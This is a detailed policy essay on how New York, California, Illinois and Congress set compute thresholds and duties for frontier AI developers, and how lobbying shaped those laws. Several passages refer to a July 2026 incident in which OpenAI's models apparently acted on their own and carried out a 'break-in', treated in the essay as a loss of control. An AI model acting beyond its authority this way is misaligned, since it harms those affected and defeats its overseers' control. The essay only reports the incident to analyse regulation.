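The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in of July 2026. Companies would have had to report when a frontier model acted without a user's request, or its technical controls critically failed, in a way that demonstrated a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. If the two models met the bill's compute and cost tests, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell state officials. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to replace most of it with language from California's SB 53. The new version takes effect in January 2027.

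### What changed and what stayed

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* reproduces the text that both houses passed in June 2025. Two law firm articles, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describe in detail the version that replaced that text.

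| | Passed in June 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Cost test for the model | More than $100 million of training compute | None |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Frontier models too, if their compute cost more than $5 million | No separate rule |
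| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
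| Incidents to report | Events that show an increased risk | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewritten law keeps the figure of 10^26 but covers different companies. At the early-2024 prices that Clark used, 1.2 × 10^26 operations cost about $83 million. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trained such a model would not have been covered by the original law but will have the full set of duties under the new one. A start-up without revenue that spent $138 million on 2 × 10^26 operations would have had every duty under the original law but will now have only the lighter ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Safe Superintelligence,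 former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's company, as a likely example of such a start-up. In November 2026, California's officials recommended counting research spending, which would move their state towards the test New York had dropped.

The loss of the distillation clause probably matters less than critics thought, because every duty in the original version fell on "large developers", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, explains that the clause was meant to reach companies like DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that Hochul had "let China off the hook". But a company whose only frontier model was one it had distilled for $6 million would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that already trained very large ones.

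The ban on release was a red line like the one in SB 1047. The Attorney General could have gone to court over a model that its developer considered safe, because the text did not limit the ban to cases where a company's own tests found an unreasonable risk. Some accounts, including Transformer's, describe the ban as having that limit. American legislatures had now passed two such bans for frontier models, and governors had kept both from lasting.

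The rewrite of the incident-reporting rules used only 12 lines of California's text, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The theft of a model's weights was originally reportable if it showed an increased risk, but now it must first result in death or injury. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, had deliberately avoided that condition because his office considered the theft itself enough of a warning.

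Cooley says the rewrite removed yearly audits and whistleblower protections from the original law, but legislators had taken both out before the bill passed in June, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, said his office believed that existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

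The new version also adds a filing requirement that neither the original nor SB 53 has. A large frontier developer must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, whereas in California outsiders have to estimate which companies are above both thresholds.

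### How a governor can rewrite a bill

In most American states a governor can sign a bill or veto it. New York's governor can also bargain over the text after the legislature has voted, through a practice called chapter amendments. The governor's office sends the sponsors and legislative leaders a marked-up bill, known as a redline. If the two sides agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second one that amends it, usually early the following year.

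The timetable gives the governor leverage. As *RTFB the RAISE Act* explains, the governor has at most 30 days to decide once a bill arrives, but the bill may take six months to arrive. The RAISE Act passed on 12 June 2025 and reached Hochul in December, when the legislature was out of session and the year's deadline was close.

Hochul sent her redline on 9 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports, citing people who had seen the document, that she had crossed out the whole bill and substituted a near copy of SB 53. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the message as "Take it or leave it". MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if the legislators refused.

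Legislators had ten days to negotiate and won several points back. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the main ones. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and legislators restored 72 hours. A company must also report when it reasonably believes an incident has happened. Its safety framework must describe in "detail" how it handles risks, while the redline had required only a description of its approach. Legislators also obtained the new office and a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations, up from $1 million in the redline.

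Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", while the Public Press judged it nearly indistinguishable from California's in its effect. The Public Press seems closer to right on incidents, since a short deadline does little for events that nobody has to report. But the office may be a bigger gain than it looks. It can adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, and California's agencies have no comparable power. The office might use this power to ask about incidents like the one in July 2026, though a company could object that a rule can't go further than the statute's definition.

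Hochul's stated reason was that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She called the changes "clarifications" in her approval message, which *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes at length. She had a point about the safety plans, because the original repeatedly required "reasonable" protections and left companies to work out what those were. But deleting the ban on releasing dangerous models and cutting fines tenfold were not clarifications.

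### The campaign to change Hochul's mind

Technology groups lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). They then had six months to lobby Governor Hochul. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran the best-documented campaign. Transformer found that the group had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025 and had spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the RAISE Act appeared more than six million times.

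Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Gounardes told the Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" (venture capitalists) during the December talks. In the week of the redline, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

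Hochul was raising money for her re-election at the time. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the bill for months. The bill's supporters also raised money for her. Bores co-hosted an event in October that brought in nearly $250,000. Some of Dayen's unnamed sources suspected that she had left the bill on her desk for months to collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

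It is hard to infer a cause from these facts, because donations from both sides can't by themselves explain why one side got most of what it wanted. According to Lapowsky's sources, the redline went further than Tech:NYC had sought, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. A representative had also told *The New York Times* that the group wanted a bill closer to California's, and both accounts may be true. When Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

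Hochul also had her own reason to copy California. President Trump had announced that week that he would sign an order against state AI laws, and some people were proposing SB 53 as the basis for a national standard. She might reasonably have thought that a law matching California's would be easier to defend. The lobbying probably made the rewrite more attractive to her, but the public evidence doesn't show that she would otherwise have signed the original bill.

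Nobody seems to have disputed the 10^26 figure. Bores showed the main AI companies a draft about a year before the talks and another in December 2024, and he says some gave very substantive comments. The later dispute was over who had duties above the threshold and what those duties were.

### Whether the rewritten law has a mandate

The Senate passed the original bill 58 to 1. The Assembly passed it 119 to 22, with Democrats voting 95 to 0 and Republicans 24 to 22. The Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favour. A poll found 84% public support, although the polls on SB 1047 showed how much such figures depend on the wording of the question.

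Even then the threshold got little attention in the Senate. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* transcript (2025) shows that only Gounardes spoke on the bill. He described models at "the highest level of computing power" and warned of chemical and biological weapons, but he didn't mention 10^26 or explain why the law should start there.

The Senate passed the rewrite on 28 January 2026, again by 58 to 1. It removed the ban on dangerous releases that almost the whole Senate had voted for the previous June. The bill was one of 17 that the chamber passed in a row that afternoon without discussion, many of them amendments to the previous year's laws, according to the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026). The only opponent, Senator Walczyk, also cast the only vote against five of the others, so even his vote may have had little to do with AI.

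There is a good case that this was still democratic. Both houses voted on the amendment, and voters can hold their members accountable for it at the next election. New Yorkers also elected Hochul, and unlike Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047, she was about to seek another term. A governor who can veto a bill should also be able to offer to sign a weaker one. If the legislature had refused to bargain and she had vetoed the bill, New York would have had no law unless the legislature overrode her. The June majorities exceeded the two thirds needed to do so, but New York's legislators seldom override vetoes.

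New York's legislators could also have kept the ban by not voting, an option Californians lacked in 2024. Hochul had already signed the original bill, which would have taken effect on 19 March 2026 without an amendment. Legislators were formally free to vote no in January, but not in practice, because a governor cheated in this way would not sign another bill on a promise, and the legislature needs such promises for many bills a year. Gounardes's spokesman told the Public Press that legislators would not be "doing our jobs correctly" if the amendment was not finished by 19 March.

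They did miss the date, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the Assembly passed the amendment on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. So the original act's ban may have been in force for eight days, apparently without anyone using it.

The June text is better evidence of what legislators wanted, since they accepted the January text to avoid a veto. A compromise of that kind between two elected branches can be legitimate. The case for this one is weaker because a few people negotiated it in ten days of private talks, and the public debate that might have made up for that never took place. Newsom's veto left California without a law for a year, but he had to explain it in a letter that anyone could criticise. New York got a law sooner, but no senator had to explain in the chamber why the ban was gone.

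The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, written before the rewrite, objected that the bill let the Attorney General, rather than the legislature, decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The rewrite removed that discretion along with the ban. But it gave broad rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, whose head is appointed by the governor rather than elected like the Attorney General.

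### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's models began their attack. It takes effect in January 2027, on the same day as New York's law. The act has the same basic structure as the other two states' laws and closely follows their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer is again one with more than $500 million in revenue, and the fines match New York's.

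ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The bill was introduced in January 2025, but most of its present content probably came later, since it relies on definitions that California settled only that September. According to BillTrack50, it moved to the second chamber on 21 May 2026 and won final passage eight days later, on 29 May.

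Illinois added its own provisions to what it copied. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this duty has "no analog in California or New York law". Legislators in California and New York had considered the same idea and dropped it. Unlike the final New York law, the Illinois act also protects whistleblowers, and it stops cities in the state from making their own AI rules.

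Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, but an audit of compliance can only verify what the law requires. An auditor can find that a company tested a model badly or ignored the risk limit in its own framework. If the company kept to that limit, the auditor has nothing to report, however reckless the limit is. The audit makes a company's promises harder to break, but it doesn't set a red line. Because the developer hires the auditor, Illinois will also face the conflict of interest that Bullock saw in California's later proposal.

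The audits may still help people outside Illinois. The same few companies are above the thresholds in all three states, and each company is likely to use a similar framework in each state. The act has rules for publishing the results, so Californians and New Yorkers should be able to learn from an Illinois audit whether a company is doing what it told their own governments it would do.

### One number in three states

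The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model emerging in these laws, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork. Both descriptions fit because the laws' definitions are nearly the same but the duties they impose differ.

One could read the shared definition as agreement among three legislatures, any of which could have picked another figure. With support from both parties and mostly by very large majorities, they accepted 10^26 as the point where special duties begin. A common figure is also practical because a company can work out once whether it is a frontier developer. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, argued that copying California would help create "a de facto national standard".

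But agreement on a number is good evidence for it only if people reached it independently. New York's original bill combined 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million, the same pair as the final text of SB 1047, and Bores's first draft went to companies around the time of Newsom's veto. SB 1047 had used the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, where it was a placeholder. The final New York definition is California's almost word for word, and by then California's legislators had deleted the only reason they had ever given for the figure.

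So the threshold looks copied, with little sign of fresh deliberation in New York's Senate or in Illinois's quick final vote. Legislators did more to shape the duties. New York's fought for a shorter deadline and a new office, and Illinois's adopted an audit requirement that two larger states had given up.

A legislature can legitimately copy a definition. American states have adopted shared texts for decades, and the New York session that produced the RAISE Act also updated the state's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions. The experts who draft that code publish comments explaining their choices, so a legislator who copies it can find out why a rule is written as it is. Nobody has published comparable comments explaining the 10^26 threshold.

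When a state copies another state's definition, it also copies any mistakes in it. New York adopted California's narrow list of reportable incidents before anyone had seen it fail, and Illinois, which followed the same definitions, probably did too. California may correct its list in 2027, but the New York and Illinois legislatures would have to pass their own corrections.

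## The federal dispute over 10^25 or 10^26

Congress could fix the states' narrow lists of reportable incidents with one law, and it could also bar states from having such lists. The main proposals in Washington would do both, but they differ on whether national rules should start at 10^26 operations, as in the three states, or at 10^25, as in the EU.

### Three texts

In 2025 Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, had supported the moratorium, which would have replaced state laws with almost nothing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts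 agreed to a bill that combined preemption with new federal duties. She agreed because of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced in April 2026.

Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covered jobs, education and research as well as frontier models. In July they introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists four more sponsors, including Scott Peters, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024.

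The third text is a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which the company had been showing to congressional offices before Politico published it on 16 October. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it contained the policies set out in its Advanced AI Framework in June (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the terms.

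| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over three years | Large developers |
| Outside checks | Verifiers licensed by a federal agency | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence |
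| Emergency power to stop a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce can issue an order | The Commerce Department must ask a federal court |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Those on frontier AI transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting | Some of those on the same three subjects |

The two congressional texts share a compute threshold but cover different companies. The June draft exempted any company with annual revenue of $50 million or less. The FRONTIER Act drops that exemption, so a company like Safe Superintelligence would have some duties as soon as it started a training run meant to pass 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.

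A developer falls in the "large" tier if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year. The "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Because each tier requires both amounts, a company that spends $3 billion before it has a product to sell avoids the heavier duties. California's officials want to close the same gap in their state's law by counting research spending.

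Both congressional texts would probably have required OpenAI to report the July break-in, provided its models were above 10^26. Both count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if no one is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act cut the normal reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

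The bill has not moved since then. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. No member of Congress has introduced Anthropic's draft.

### What the states would lose

Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but argued that Congress should not pass it as written. He liked the power it gave federal officials to set minimum standards. He pointed out that under California's law, Elon Musk's xAI can comply with a framework that describes its safety practices only cursorily, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, a federal agency could have set rules for the content and quality of such documents.

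Bullock objected to the preemption clause. The draft defined "development" to include a company's decision, before release, about whether a model was safe enough. Nobody could be sure which state laws a court would strike down. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents in place of state rules on the same subjects.

The FRONTIER Act comes close to that. It displaces state rules only in those three areas, and *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. But the new clause drops the three-year limit and has no end date. *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* (Rep. Trahan's office) describes the earlier clause, which would have expired automatically and forced Congress to look at the bargain again.

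The change matters for the proposals that California's officials made in November. States could no longer require outside verification or wider incident reports, but they might still be able to cap recursive self-improvement, because a cap is not a rule about transparency, auditing or reporting. The June draft would very likely have blocked such a cap as a regulation of development. On this reading, the FRONTIER Act would remove most of the states' power to monitor frontier developers but leave them some power to set red lines. A court might read the bill as blocking more than this, because it protects state rules on the use of AI only if they put no obligations on developers over training or release.

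### Who could stop a model

None of the three texts forbids a company from exceeding the compute threshold. Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act does set a standard for acceptable risk. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. Licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers meet this standard. It sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could carry a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

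The emergency power is the closest thing to a red line. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's training, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold for harm is the same as in California's law. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can issue it without warning if the danger is too close to wait. The company can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. Disobeying an order can bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

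Anthropic's draft uses the same amounts of harm, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could block anything. This protects companies from a mistaken or vindictive official. It also causes delay, although judges can act within a day when they have to. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order comes first, and courts can review it before it becomes final only on constitutional grounds.

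The threshold therefore matters more here than in the state laws. The Secretary's emergency power applies only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it was. Anthropic's draft would cover more models but make each one harder for the government to stop. Congress could combine the lower threshold with the stronger power, though neither text does.

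### Is 10^25 still the frontier?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the lower figure the day after the leak. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

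Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's argument that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then also cover much weaker ones. Large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than smaller rivals, so the rules might protect the companies they were meant to restrain.

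Anthropic's answer is the other half of its definition, which limits the draft's duties to large developers rather than everyone who passes 10^25. The framework describes those duties as obligations for "the companies building the most capable AI models".

The size condition spares start-ups a large developer's duties while they remain small. At the early-2024 prices Clark used, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a young company might raise from investors. Cheaper chips would let more small companies pass 10^25, but wouldn't push them over the size condition.

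Sacks wrote "eventually", though, and start-ups may outgrow an exemption based on size. A size condition like California's $500 million in revenue would cover a successful software company that trained a modest model for its own products, even if it never came near the frontier, as well as many established technology firms. The condition therefore answers the claim about start-ups but not the claim about "most of Silicon Valley", which depends on where Congress sets the condition and whether it counts revenue, spending or both.

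His comparison is also weaker than it seems, because if leading models take 10^27 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times too low by the same standard. A first filter should be set below the most advanced models, and it should be judged by how many harmless models it brings in and what that costs their developers. The EU already applies a 10^25 threshold, so companies that sell their models there have to meet similar duties anyway.

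### Figures that only the developers have

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reportedly said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. If so, those models were below the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained or started training even one larger model. But the smaller models would not need the reports required for each new frontier model, and the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend them under the emergency power.

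This statement and Sacks's figure of 10^27 could both be true. A company may release several small models for each large one, so "most" of its models can be below 10^26 while its best is far above. The two men may also be counting different things. The congressional texts count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, while engineers often quote only the main training run.

McCandlish's statement also does not show that 10^25 would cover the models he meant. Some might have taken 8 × 10^25 operations and others 8 × 10^24, and only the first group would exceed Anthropic's proposed threshold.

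Outsiders cannot settle any of this, because developers rarely publish their training compute. They keep the figure secret because it would help rivals estimate how efficient their methods are. Legislators therefore have to choose a number without knowing which models it would cover, while the companies that advise them do know. Anthropic can work out exactly how 10^25 and 10^26 would affect its own products, but Obernolte and Trahan have to rely on outside estimates or on what companies choose to tell them.

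Their bill would only partly correct this. Reports on new models would have to cover capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but the official summary doesn't list compute among their contents. Verifiers would see the largest developers' internal records, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. Congress would therefore need another law to lower a 10^26 threshold if it learned that most dangerous models were below it, whereas the Under Secretary could raise a 10^25 threshold that proved too low. That is a reason to start with 10^25 while the data stay private.

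### A company drafting its own law

In response to the leak, Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft covered too many companies, while safety advocates objected that it required too little of them. Both suspected regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage.

Safety advocates base their case on the duties in the draft rather than its compute threshold. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads like business interests winning out over safety. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Stanciuc reports Bullock's warning that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier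 must show that it is independent of the industry, and can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe.

Anthropic also had a recent reason to want limits on the government's power to stop a model. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Anthropic's draft would let agencies and officials suspend a model only through the new court procedure. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The clause plainly serves Anthropic, but that doesn't make it wrong. Bullock, who criticised the draft, had also objected that the government acted in June without due process. The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier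 model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the process in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains, and that a weak draft can become the starting point for negotiations.

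Anthropic said in June that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, Anthropic conceded that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The best argument that this is not regulatory capture is the threshold Anthropic is asking for. If McCandlish is right, a 10^26 threshold would leave out most of the company's recent models, and the lower one it wants would probably cover more of them. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have quietly supported the higher figure.

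But a rule can cost the company that proposed it money and still help it against competitors. If compliance cost every covered company $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. Anthropic would also pay less than most if the law mainly required what it already does. CSIS found that state bills that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. It also found that Anthropic's 2025 proposal was among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and the only one without security measures. By June 2026 the company was proposing mandatory security programmes and independent evaluation. Its position has therefore become stricter, though its own practices may have too.

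Three kinds of evidence would better test the claim of capture. Data on compliance costs at companies of different sizes, perhaps from the EU, would show whether the burden falls hardest on smaller rivals. Compute figures for each company's models would show which companies have products between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic's conduct in negotiations would show its priorities, since a company concerned mainly with safety should accept its own threshold combined with the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and emergency orders. So far, the choice of 10^25 is a weak sign of capture. The clauses on evaluators and on stopping a model are a more serious sign, and Sacks's objection doesn't address them.

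### The new Congress

Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses with the old Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs. Semafor reported in the autumn that only a different bill had a real chance of passing before then. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft, which the public had not seen. According to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk, disagreements with Anthropic then put the agreement on hold. Knowing whether the company wanted stricter or weaker terms would help a good deal in judging the charge of capture.

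Democrats will control both houses from January, so they will chair the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. That probably makes broad preemption harder to pass, since Obernolte took a long time to find one Democrat who would accept it. Democrats could also insist on a lower threshold or stronger duties. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so some Republicans will have to agree. Republicans have wanted preemption for years and are unlikely to give up their best bargaining position without getting something in return.

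The majority can investigate without Trump's signature. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a plan, led by Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, for a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to it. Such a committee could require each developer to report the training compute of every model it released in 2026, and could publish the totals without naming the models.

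## What lobbying changed in these laws

The companies that keep their training compute private also lobby over the laws that depend on it. Bills in California and New York changed a great deal under industry pressure, but the 10^26 figure did not. This suggests that lobbying may have mostly left the compute threshold alone and removed the consequences of crossing it, especially audits, large penalties and bans on release.

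### Before and after

The table compares an early version of each text with the latest one. For SB 53, the early version is from July 2025 and was the first to contain the main duties.

| Law | Early threshold | Final threshold | Main duties, early version | Main duties, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^26, in Spain's draft | 10^25 | Parliament's position: substantial duties for all foundation models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security above the threshold; mostly documentation below it |
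| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26, or equivalent performance | 10^26 and a training cost over $100 million | No training or release at unreasonable risk; fines even without harm | No release at unreasonable risk; yearly audits; fines only after harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26; main duties from $100 million in revenue | 10^26; main duties from $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks; yearly audits from 2030; fines up to $10 million | Safety frameworks; no audits; fines up to $1 million |
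| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 and a training cost over $100 million | 10^26; main duties from $500 million in revenue | No release at unreasonable risk; yearly audits, dropped before passage; fines up to $30 million | Safety frameworks; no ban; no audits; fines up to $3 million; filing with a state office |
| SB 315 (from January 2027) | Little to compare, since most of the text probably came after introduction | 10^26; main duties from $500 million in revenue | See left | Safety frameworks; yearly audits from 2028; fines up to $3 million |
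| Federal bill (pending) | 10^26; main duties from $500 million in revenue | 10^26; main duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Licensed verifiers | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers; yearly audits; an emergency power to stop a model |

The hypothesis fits New York best. Hochul's rewrite kept the 10^26 threshold, deleted the ban on dangerous releases and cut the fines tenfold. The objections of one trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), follow the same pattern. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (CCIA, 2025), published while Hochul was still deciding, criticised the RAISE Act's pre-release safeguards, its fines and the idea of mandatory audits. CCIA also asked her to veto the bill, but it did not object to the 10^26 threshold.

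Large developers such as OpenAI and Google have a reason not to contest the compute threshold, because they are above any number under discussion. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in some of their smaller models, but the law would apply to the companies either way. Their compliance costs depend on the duties it imposes. Google is a partial exception, because it argued in Brussels against using compute at all. The threshold matters more to companies near it and to their investors, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and David Sacks have attacked it most loudly.

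The EU is the clearest failure of the hypothesis. There the number did move, by a factor of ten, and against industry's wishes.

The conditions attached to the compute threshold also changed which companies the laws cover, even though the number of operations stayed the same. SB 1047's cost test raised the effective threshold, and the revenue tests in the later laws exempt some companies from the full set of duties. These conditions are harder to attribute to industry lobbying. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed a test based on size, and CCIA complained that both states' bills focused on large developers even though small ones could also build risky models. Legislators may have wanted to protect start-ups, which is the reason the Assembly committee gave.

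The duties did not always shrink, either. Illinois enacted the audits that two larger states had dropped, and the federal bill gained an emergency power between June and July 2026. SB 1047 kept its ban on release through every round of amendments, but the governor vetoed the whole bill.

The compute threshold in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act stayed the same from the strongest draft to the final law, while audits, penalties and New York's ban were weakened or removed.

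Even that comparison starts too late to show influence on the threshold itself. Wiener took the 10^26 figure from Biden's order, and the figure had already appeared in a paper that AI company employees helped write. A sponsor who wants a bill to pass may also choose a threshold that exempts most potential opponents, leaving them no need to lobby against it.

### The money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending. Fortune (2026) counted 307 federal lobbyists working for those three companies and for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI early in 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

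Anthropic and OpenAI spend far less on lobbying than the older technology companies. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's federal lobbying at $1.6 million and OpenAI's at $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second. These figures don't separate lobbying on compute thresholds from other AI lobbying, which may also cover chip exports or data centres. They also exclude lobbying of state legislatures, which wrote every American compute threshold now in law.

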